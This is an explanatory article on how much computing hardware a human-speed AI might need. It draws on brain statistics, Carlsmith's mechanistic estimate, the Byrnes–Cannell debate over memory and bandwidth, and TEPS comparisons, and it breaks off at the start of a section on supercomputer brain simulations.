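# How much hardware a human-speed AI needs: estimates from the brain, from brain simulations and from AI systems in use

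## The question and the brain as a reference machine

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. It has roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and some 100 trillion connections between them. Because its size can be measured and its abilities are familiar, people who study artificial intelligence (AI) have long used it as a yardstick for computers. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of AI, both tried to estimate when affordable machines would match it.

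The question is how large a computer must be to run an AI at brain speed, meaning that the AI does a given piece of thinking in the time a person takes. The comparison depends on the task, since a pocket calculator does long division faster than any person but cannot summarise a letter.

The question also covers only running a finished AI. Creating one takes far more computing, because developers train a system by running it again and again. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that trained on about 5 million games of Go.

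### Units of hardware size

The most common measure of how large a computer is is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a format like scientific notation. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, a $10,000 graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, reached up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a 1 followed by 14 zeros. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, between three and four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

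Arithmetic circuits need data to work on, so they sit idle when a computer is short of memory, memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Memory, measured in bytes, is the amount of data a machine can hold ready for use. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic circuits, and interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it moves between chips.

Simulating a mouse brain can take more GPUs for memory than for arithmetic. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that a fairly simple model of the mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and between 1 and 2 terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent GPU, can do the arithmetic, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take four to seven of them to hold the model. That count doesn't allow for traffic between the chips.

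The ratio of memory to arithmetic speed in supercomputers also changes over time. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with the American supercomputer El Capitan in 2024. Arithmetic speed rose about 42,400-fold and memory capacity about 540-fold, so El Capitan has roughly 80 times less memory per FLOP/s. A 2004 rule of thumb for converting FLOP/s into machine size would now be off by a factor of about 80 for any program that fills the machine's memory.

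The remaining units are physical: number of chips, watts, kilograms and litres. A figure in FLOP/s is not enough to determine any of them. A chip count means little unless the chip model is specified. Watts depend on how efficient the chips are and how fully the program uses them. Mass and volume depend on what one includes, since the rack, cabling and cooling weigh far more than the bare chips.

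### The brain's own figures

A neuron receives signals from other neurons, mostly through branching fibres called dendrites. It sends its own signals, brief electrical pulses called spikes, down another fibre, the axon. The axon branches and connects to other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists think much of learning and memory consists of these changes.

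| Quantity | Usual figure | Range across sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 61 to 99 billion |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Mass | 1.4 kg | 1.3 to 1.4 kg |
| Volume | 1.2 litres | 1.0 to 1.4 litres |
| Power | 20 watts | 15 to 20 watts |

The usual count of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to a 2009 study of four male brains, which averaged 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the average man is wide, at 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers age, sex, brain weight and undetected laboratory error, but none of them clearly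 explains the gap. The gap matters little for hardware estimates, because the highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 1.6, while other uncertainties span many factors of ten. The neurons are also spread very unevenly. Zanichelli and colleagues put 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up a tenth of its volume, and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex.

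Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* gives the usual figure of about 100 trillion synapses, or more than a thousand per neuron. This is probably low, because the most precise count that Zanichelli and colleagues cite is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex alone, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. By comparison, the fruit fly, the first adult animal of any complexity whose brain researchers have mapped in full, has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

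The brain's mass and volume are uncontroversial. *Synapses* gives an average mass of 1.4 kilograms, about 2% of body weight. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) puts the brain's power use at 20 watts, while *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts it at about 15 watts.

There is no comparable figure for the brain in FLOP/s or in bytes. Researchers can measure a brain's weight and oxygen consumption, but neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so anyone who estimates the brain's speed in FLOP/s must first decide which of a neuron's activities are worth computing. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which attempts to measure the computing capacity of whole civilisations, acknowledges that the amount of computation in a brain "has no canonical answer". For the brain's memory, that paper uses a round figure of 10¹⁵ bytes, while a 2026 model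 by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, described by Wang, gives a maximum of 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, several thousand times as much. The two figures rest on different theories of how the brain stores information.

### Two benchmarks: the brain and the simulated brain

Arguments about AI hardware use the brain in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms, draws 20 watts and thinks at human speed, so the laws of physics allow a thinking machine of that size. It does not follow that the silicon chips factories can now make could do the same in the same space.

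A brain simulation is a program that computes the activity of model neurons and synapses, whether or not any thinking results. A brain emulation is a simulation accurate enough to think and behave as the original brain would. The hardware used for a simulation shows how much computing power one way of copying the brain needs on present chips, and that amount depends heavily on how much detail the programmers copy. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave requirements from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for the human brain, depending on the level of detail.

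Usage of "simulation" and "emulation" varies. Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, and an emulation as one that reproduces those causes too. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. The diary model is not a brain simulation in the sense used for supercomputer runs, because it doesn't model the writer's neurons. In either sense of "simulation", a program with as many neurons as a human brain may still fall well short of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the human-scale runs so far as feasibility tests.

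Most AI copies neither the brain's wiring nor its cells. Carlsmith explains what the two benchmarks can show about such AI by comparing the brain to a bridge. A town wants to know whether it has enough bricks to build a bridge, and it has one existing bridge to study. If that bridge is made of brick, the number of bricks in it is certainly enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, somebody has to work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, and the number of bricks the bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear meaning until one says what the answer is for.

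The brain's mass and power set an upper limit on what an AI needs only if engineers can build hardware that does as much useful work per kilogram and per watt as brain tissue, and somebody can write or train the software for it. They set a lower limit only if the brain is close to the best possible design. Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that it is. Evolution had to build brains that could grow from an embryo, fit in a skull and live on a limited supply of food, and it could never start the design again from scratch. The contrary view is that biology has had a very long time to become efficient, and may process information in ways that digital computers need large resources to reproduce. Neither argument includes a number, but Carlsmith finds the case for smaller requirements stronger.

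The conditions are different for a simulation. If it truly emulates a brain and keeps pace with a living one, its hardware is enough for at least one AI that thinks at human speed, namely the simulation itself. If it only produces spikes in plausible patterns, its hardware is not an upper limit, because thinking may depend on details that the programmers left out, and adding them would take more hardware. The simulation's hardware would be a lower limit only if any machine that thinks had to do the work of all those neurons in some form. There is little reason to expect this. A program that simulates a pocket calculator transistor by transistor does far more arithmetic than the calculator's sums require. Carlsmith raises the same worry about brains, noting that this way of counting might well overstate the capacity of a human-built computer.

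One working example proves that some amount of hardware is enough. Showing that less would fail is generally harder, because the argument must cover every possible design, including those nobody has thought of.

### Fermi estimates

Many of the figures in this field are Fermi estimates, which multiply a few guessed quantities to get a rough number that should be right to within a factor of ten or so. They are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who liked to ask his students how many piano tuners worked in Chicago. NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* goes through the steps. Chicago has about 3 million people, which makes 750,000 families at four to a family. If one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. At four pianos a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, a tuner services 1,000, so the city has about 150 tuners. According to NASA's page, this should be off by a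 factor of two or three at most, and the true number is certainly not 15 or 1,500.

The method is more accurate than it looks because some guesses are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If nine guesses are multiplied together, each typically off by a factor of two in either direction, and their errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√9, or 8. It would be off by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, only if all nine guesses were off in the same direction.

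Errors do not always cancel, however. The piano estimate rests on an unstated assumption that every piano is tuned once a year, and if that is wrong, nothing offsets the error. Estimates for the brain have the same weakness. The number of neurons is known to within a factor of two, but the amount of arithmetic that can stand in for one neuron is much less certain. Carlsmith's main range runs from 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. With one factor that uncertain, measuring the others more carefully hardly improves the estimate.

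### Why forecasters ask

The oldest reason to estimate how much hardware would match a brain is to predict when enough will be available for human-level AI. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, described two extreme possibilities. In one, the brain relies on simple methods, and AI as capable as a person will appear soon after somebody can afford a computer as powerful as a brain. In the other, the brain's methods are so clever that no affordable amount of hardware makes up for not knowing them. Most possibilities lie in between, so the date is informative but not decisive. The published estimates left the date very uncertain. Grace found that, at 2015 prices, hardware to match a brain cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour. Grace also noted that if the world passed the threshold and human-level AI did not appear, hardware could not have been the only thing missing.

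Capable AI systems have since come into wide use, and the machines they run on are a kind of evidence Grace did not have. Forecasters still use the estimates, partly because the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it. Open Philanthropy was interested in Carlsmith's work because of that link.

A second reason is to judge how many AIs the world's existing chips could run, which is their total capacity divided by the capacity that one running copy, or instance, requires. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* similarly expresses computing capacity in "brain-equivalents" of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. The paper presents this unit as a convenience and does not claim that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would reproduce a mind. Its range for the unit extends a factor of ten in either direction, so any count based on it is uncertain by the same factor. Whichever resource runs out first also limits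 the count. For the mouse model above, counting by FLOP/s alone would give at least four times as many simulated mice as the chips' memory could hold.

The third reason is that the amount of hardware an AI needs affects whether governments could enforce limits on powerful AI by restricting hardware. Inspectors can find a building that draws as much electricity as a town, but they would be very unlikely to find a machine that fits in a cupboard and draws no more than a kettle. A rule based on today's requirements would also become less effective as chips and software improved. Both have a lot of room to improve, since the brain, the only machine known to think at human speed, would fit in a shoebox.

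## Estimates from counting the brain's parts

The most direct way to estimate the brain's FLOP/s is to count its working parts, work out how much arithmetic could replace each one, and multiply. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls this the mechanistic method and trusts it more than alternatives such as scaling up from programs that do the job of one brain region. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, but did not choose them at random and suspects that the group favours low estimates.

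Most of the chemistry inside a neuron is left out of this method. Carlsmith argues that events inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones would therefore do the cell's job, even if it left out everything else. Most of these signals are spikes. Cells also influence each other through chemicals that drift between them, direct electrical contacts and weak electric fields. Carlsmith expects these to add little to the computation needed, because they are slower than spikes, less precise, rarer or less clearly involved in thinking.

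### Multiplying it out

For the synapses, Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes arriving at each one per second and by the number of floating-point operations needed to reproduce the effect of one arriving spike.

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith uses a spike rate of 0.1 to 1 per second. Many earlier estimates used 10 or even 100, and some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain does not have enough energy for all of them to do so. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex's energy supply allows an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 if every assumption errs towards spikes using less energy. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. Electrode recordings tend to give higher rates, possibly because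 experimenters mostly find the neurons that fire often. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them.

Simulating the effect of one arriving spike could take as little as a single operation. The spike pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can reproduce this with one addition. The numbers need not be very precise. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the strength of a synapse carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, where standard floating-point numbers use 32 bits. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 operations, to allow for complications. Sarpeshkar, for instance, assumed 40 operations per spike in 2010, because the current that a spike lets into the cell rises and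 fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the shape of this rise and fall may affect when the cell fires.

An estimate must also count the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, given its inputs. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the need to update neurons more often roughly offsets this. A synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, about once a second at most, while a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second to catch the moment when it fires.

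The computation needed per neuron depends on the model. An integrate-and-fire model adds up a neuron's inputs and produces a spike when the total crosses a threshold, which takes about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model computes the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, which takes about 120 operations for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses this as the high figure because he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider the model more detailed than thinking requires.

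| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Operations per arriving spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **All synapses, FLOP/s** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **All neurons (10¹¹), FLOP/s** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| **Sum, FLOP/s** | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

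The middle column gives the geometric mean of the low and high values. Carlsmith rounds the range to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, since a factor of two hardly matters at this precision. The low and high totals for the synapses differ by four orders of magnitude. One comes from the number of synapses, one from the spike rate and two from the FLOP needed per spike. Better microscopes and electrodes could narrow the first two ranges, but narrowing the third requires knowing which of a synapse's activities matter.

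The total also depends on when a synapse's operations are counted. Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives, but many simulations update every synapse at every time step, even if no spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, that makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, each taking one or more operations. This gives a total 1,000 to 10,000 times higher for the same brain, because nearly all the updates are to idle synapses.

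### Whether simple neurons are good enough

The table assumes that fairly simple models of neurons are adequate, and some evidence supports this. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a simple model of how cells in the retina respond to a film. Its predictions had a correlation of about 80% with the real responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings of the film had a correlation of only 85 to 90%, so a better model could improve on it only slightly. More evidence comes from a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different cell properties and synapse strengths produced much the same rhythm. A program that only had to reproduce the rhythm would therefore not need to model each cell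 exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do.

The main reason for doubt is that dendrites may do some computing of their own. When several inputs arrive close together on one branch, they can set off a local spike there, making the branch's response larger than the sum of its inputs. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that this cannot add much computation, because dendrites branch like a tree. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 operations to add them up and perhaps 10 more to convert the sum into an output, or 1,010 in all. If the inputs are divided among 10 branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and converts its own sum before passing it on, the number of operations rises to only 1,120. A tree cannot have more branching points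 than inputs, so even in the extreme case the number would rise about elevenfold.

Amodei's comparison is with a program that handles every input at every time step. Carlsmith's lower estimate counts computation only for spikes, so it could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000 if a program had to recompute 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron every millisecond.

Beniaguev and colleagues obtained a much higher figure in 2020. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Running that network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ such neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the highest total in the table. NMDA receptors made up most of the difficulty in predicting the neuron's output. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects from the simulation, a network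 with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith treats the size of the network needed to imitate a neuron as a sign that neurons may be more complex than they look, but not as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might well do the same job, and they were trying to match the exact timing of spikes and the cell's voltage, which the brain's performance may not depend on. Needing a large network to predict a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron could do the network's work, just as a hurricane couldn't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test: teaching a single living neuron a task that such a network can learn, like recognising handwritten digits.

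Learning adds another uncertain amount of computation. The standard way to train an AI network is to run it forwards and then backwards to work out how each connection should change, which roughly doubles the computation needed to run it. Some models of biological learning keep several variables for each synapse, and Carlsmith guesses, with little confidence, that these could raise the computation needed by 2 to 30 times. Other changes are too rare to add much. An adult brain grows at most a few hundred new neurons a day, and in adult mice only 3 to 5% of the small outgrowths on which synapses form come and go in two weeks. Ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, so if computation is proportional to energy use, learning would at most double the total.

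Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are subjective. The 10¹⁵ figure is close to the middle of the table, while 10²¹ would be enough even if each neuron needed nearly as much computation as in the model by Beniaguev and colleagues.

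### The limit from the brain's power supply

Physics also limits how many bits the brain can erase per second, regardless of how many parts it has. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20 watts, so it could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

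Computers erase bits whenever they do ordinary arithmetic. If a chip adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, the two original numbers can't be recovered. If each operation erased only one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could reach 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives about 10²¹ for 8-bit operations, and 10¹⁹ for a computer whose multiplying circuits worked like today's.

The argument's weakness is that it limits how many bits the brain can erase, not how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match it. In theory, a machine can carry out arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits. If the brain did this, a conventional computer might need more FLOP/s than the limit implies.

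Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain is nowhere near that efficient. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar case in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A typical spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT, and he doubts that the brain does millions of operations' worth of unavoidable computing for each spike. Much of the energy is used to carry signals along axons, which doesn't require erasing any bits. The ceiling therefore depends on how neurons appear to use their energy as well as on Landauer's principle.

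### Why finer detail costs so much more

Carlsmith asks how little detail would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap instead sets out a series of levels of detail and estimates the hardware needed to simulate a human brain in real time at each.

| Level | What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Spikes and the strengths of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents along each cell's branches | 10²² |
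| Metabolome | The above, and the chemicals inside the cells | 10²⁵ |

Each figure is the number of pieces in the model multiplied by the operations per piece at each time step and the number of time steps per second. Finer detail tends to raise all three. At the level of spikes, a program might update 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times a second with 10 operations per update, for a total of 10¹⁹ operations per second. Carlsmith points out that the roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ does not seem to fit its own method.

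A program that simulates electrical currents has to divide each cell into short compartments and solve several equations for each one. It also has to take shorter time steps, because currents can change within a fraction of a millisecond. If 10¹⁵ compartments each took 1,000 operations, 10,000 times a second, the total would be 10²² operations per second. Adding the cell's chemistry means tracking many substances in each compartment and the reactions between them. If the program had to track a thousand times as many quantities at the same rate, the total would be 10²⁵. Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules, the most detailed level listed, would take 10⁴³.

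The roadmap's lowest figure in the table is above Carlsmith's whole range, although both describe spikes and synapses. The main reason is that Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse at every step. They also aimed for a full emulation, which is more demanding than Carlsmith's goal of a machine that can do the same tasks. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail lay between spiking networks and the metabolome. This is weak evidence, because people who attend such a workshop are not typical of neuroscientists, and the range they chose spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power.

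### The case for a single gaming card

Byrnes argues for an estimate at the low end of Carlsmith's range. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. Byrnes is 75% confident that one gaming PC from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card (8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) could run an AGI at human speed. He is 85% confident that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at no less than a fifth of human speed. Both forecasts assume that programmers have had about three years to make the software efficient after the method became widely known.

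Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation but considers 10¹⁴ synapses much more likely than 10¹⁵, partly because the higher figure is based on every neuron having as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. Byrnes also prefers a spike rate near 0.1 per second and one operation per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Software that achieved the same result without imitating neurons might need only a hundredth of that, though Byrnes admits giving no justification for this reduction. In December 2025 Byrnes added an analogy with programs that imitate old games consoles to support the reduction, and left the probabilities unchanged.

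Byrnes also estimates how much a person knows, because the card would need access to all of it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Byrnes guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 gigabytes, and that GPT-3 would still hold 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of that kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes, and Byrnes thinks 100 bits a second is, if anything, too high.

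By this estimate the brain stores only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The RTX 4090 has a memory bandwidth of about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read everything a person knows 100 times a second. Byrnes believes human thinking probably needs less bandwidth than this, because most memories stay inactive until something prompts them.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate from 10 gigabytes to as much as 100, after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly knew 9,000 or more books almost word for word. Those books would fill about 3 gigabytes compressed, and Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes kept the original probabilities, reasoning that the argument had enough margin to allow for the change. This is plausible for reading speed, since 1,000 gigabytes per second is still enough to read 100 gigabytes ten times a second. But the card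 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. If the true figure is near 100 gigabytes, most of the data would have to sit in the PC's main memory, which the card accesses much more slowly.

### The case for a thousand processors

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a single graphics processor from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace. But he says it has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold the network, so about 1,000 processors would be needed.

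Cannell also replied in a comment on Byrnes's essay. A graphics processor reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so most entries in a table of them would be zeros. Cannell estimates that a processor would have to work through 10¹⁵ entries 100 times a second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s rather than 10¹⁴.

Memory bandwidth sets a separate limit. To run one copy of the network, a processor has to fetch a synapse's strength from memory each time a spike arrives there. If 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses every second and each requires one byte, the machine must move 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 moves about 10¹² bytes per second, so 100 of them would be needed. Cannell's figure of 100 comes from this bandwidth limit, and the figure of 1,000 comes from memory capacity.

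Cannell and Byrnes disagree because Cannell assumes that a computer would have to store a number for each synapse, while Byrnes assumes that it would have to store only the learned information in the synapses. Cannell puts the brain's storage at about 5 bits per synapse, or 62.5 terabytes (5 × 10¹⁴ bits) for 10¹⁴ synapses. Computers usually handle memory in whole 8-bit bytes, and one byte per synapse comes to 100 terabytes. The next table shows how many 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 cards, or newer 288-gigabyte Blackwell Ultra cards, would hold each total.

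| What the computer stores | Memory | RTX 4090 cards | Blackwell Ultra chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, at 5 bits | 62.5 terabytes | about 2,600 | about 220 |
| Every synapse, at 1 byte | 100 terabytes | about 4,200 | about 350 |
| What the synapses have learned, 2023 estimate | 10 gigabytes | 1 | 1 |
| What the synapses have learned, 2024 upper estimate | 100 gigabytes | 5 | 1 |

Even after the correction, the two approaches differ by a factor of at least 600. The number of processors also depends on when they were made. Cannell's figure of 1,000 fits processors with 60 to 100 gigabytes of memory each, and newer chips hold several times more. A full map of the brain would need more memory than the table shows, because the computer must also record which neurons each synapse connects. A 2007 scheme from Fiala, quoted by Carlsmith, uses 128 bits per synapse to store both identity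 numbers and state, which comes to 1,600 terabytes.

### Whether a computer must store every synapse

Byrnes explains why the brain might use 1,000 synapses to store one bit. A synapse does calculations as well as storing information, and it can do them only where it is. If the brain needs the same fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 copies, whereas a computer can keep one copy and send it wherever it is needed. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex handles its own part of the scene and has to learn for itself how to detect an edge. Many image-recognition programs learn this once and apply the same numbers across the whole picture. But Byrnes concedes that the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and has no equally clear example for the rest.

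Cannell replies that compact storage increases the computation needed to use a network. A large, sparse network can answer a question by activating a small fraction of its connections, whereas a small, dense one has to use all its parameters every time. Computer graphics has the same trade-off. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it uses all its parameters to compute a single point. A larger, indexed description of the scene takes more memory but gives the answer in a few steps.

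If Cannell were right about the size of this effect, GPT-3 should need far more arithmetic than the brain's language areas to do similar work. Byrnes compared one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, with a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole, that comes to 3 × 10¹² operations, so GPT-3 uses a tenth as many on this estimate. Cannell put GPT-3's figure at about 8 × 10¹¹ operations and the brain's total at perhaps 10¹³ FLOP/s. The brain then uses less arithmetic than GPT-3, but by a factor of less than three, which Cannell considered within the margin of error. Neither comparison suggests that the brain's bulky storage saves it orders of magnitude of arithmetic, which favours Byrnes. Both assume that GPT-3 and the language areas do comparable work. Another commenter objected to a similar assumption in the memory estimate,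 that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires.

Learning is a stronger argument for Cannell's side. In the 2024 corrections, Byrnes admits that the original essay confused the information a brain holds with the capacity it needs. A brain that is still learning may have to keep track of a vast number of ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Similarly, training a large network and then compressing it gives better results than training a small one from the start. Byrnes guesses that this spare capacity matters for less than 1% of the spikes that arrive at synapses, and that a compact store could handle the rest. Nobody has measured that percentage. An AI that had finished learning could plausibly fit in Byrnes's 100 gigabytes, but one that went on learning as people do might need much more.

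Cannell's estimate of 1,000 processors is closer to Byrnes's estimate of one than it appears. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell notes that 1,000 processors could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, because all the copies can share a single set of synapse strengths. That averages one processor per copy, the same as Byrnes's figure. The two still differ on the minimum hardware needed to run even one human-speed AI, which is a large cluster for Cannell and a good gaming PC for Byrnes.

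### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

If moving data is the bottleneck, it makes sense to measure the brain by how much data it moves. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit developed for supercomputers. In the standard test, a computer searches a large random network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. The test relies heavily on memory and the connections between processors, but requires very little arithmetic.

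AI Impacts estimates the brain's score in traversed edges per second (TEPS) by treating each synapse as a link and each arriving spike as one crossing of it. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the estimate is between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The American supercomputer Sequoia had the highest score in the November 2014 rankings, 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, which is near the bottom of that range. At the prices of the time, hardware to match the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

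AI Impacts describes the estimate as a relatively independent check on those based on computation, but it shares inputs with Carlsmith's mechanistic calculation, which also starts by multiplying synapses by spikes per second. The AI Impacts estimate avoids the most doubtful factor in that calculation, the number of operations per spike, but it assumes that following a link in the test is about as hard as delivering a spike. The networks in the test have about 32 links per point, while AI Impacts counts between 3,600 and 6,400 per neuron. The test networks are also random, which probably makes them harder to search than a brain with many local connections. The estimate leaves out communication within neurons.

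Carlsmith reports two attempts to convert the brain's communication into FLOP/s, with results that differ by at least a factor of 100. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. A brain with the same ratio would correspond to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's internal communication with that of a V100, a graphics processor of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and judged the brain's to be similar or worse, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either calculation. The result depends heavily on which machine is used for comparison, because designers strike different balances between arithmetic and communication.

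### Where counting stops

Published estimates based on counting the brain's parts look more consistent than the evidence justifies. Carlsmith lists nine, made between 1989 and 2017, that multiply synapses by firing rates to get between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations per second. They differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use. All nine would be wrong if the spike at a synapse is not the right thing to count.

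More data about the brain would not necessarily settle what to count. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, an old microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. An accurate count of its transistors and their switching rate would not have shown how much arithmetic the chip was doing.

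The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that a nervous system can be hard to simulate even when a count of its parts suggests it needs little hardware. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at Carlsmith's highest figure of 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the neurons would need only 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, a few millionths of what an RTX 4090 can do. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour. The main obstacle was that researchers did not know enough about what each neuron does to write the program.

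## What brain simulations on supercomputers have needed

As with the worm, nobody knows what most individual human neurons do, so teams that simulate a whole human brain give its neurons simple, standard equations and connect them at random, with probabilities taken from brain scans or general anatomy. These simplifications have let them run models with as many neurons as a human brain on some of the world's largest computers.

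### One step of a simulation

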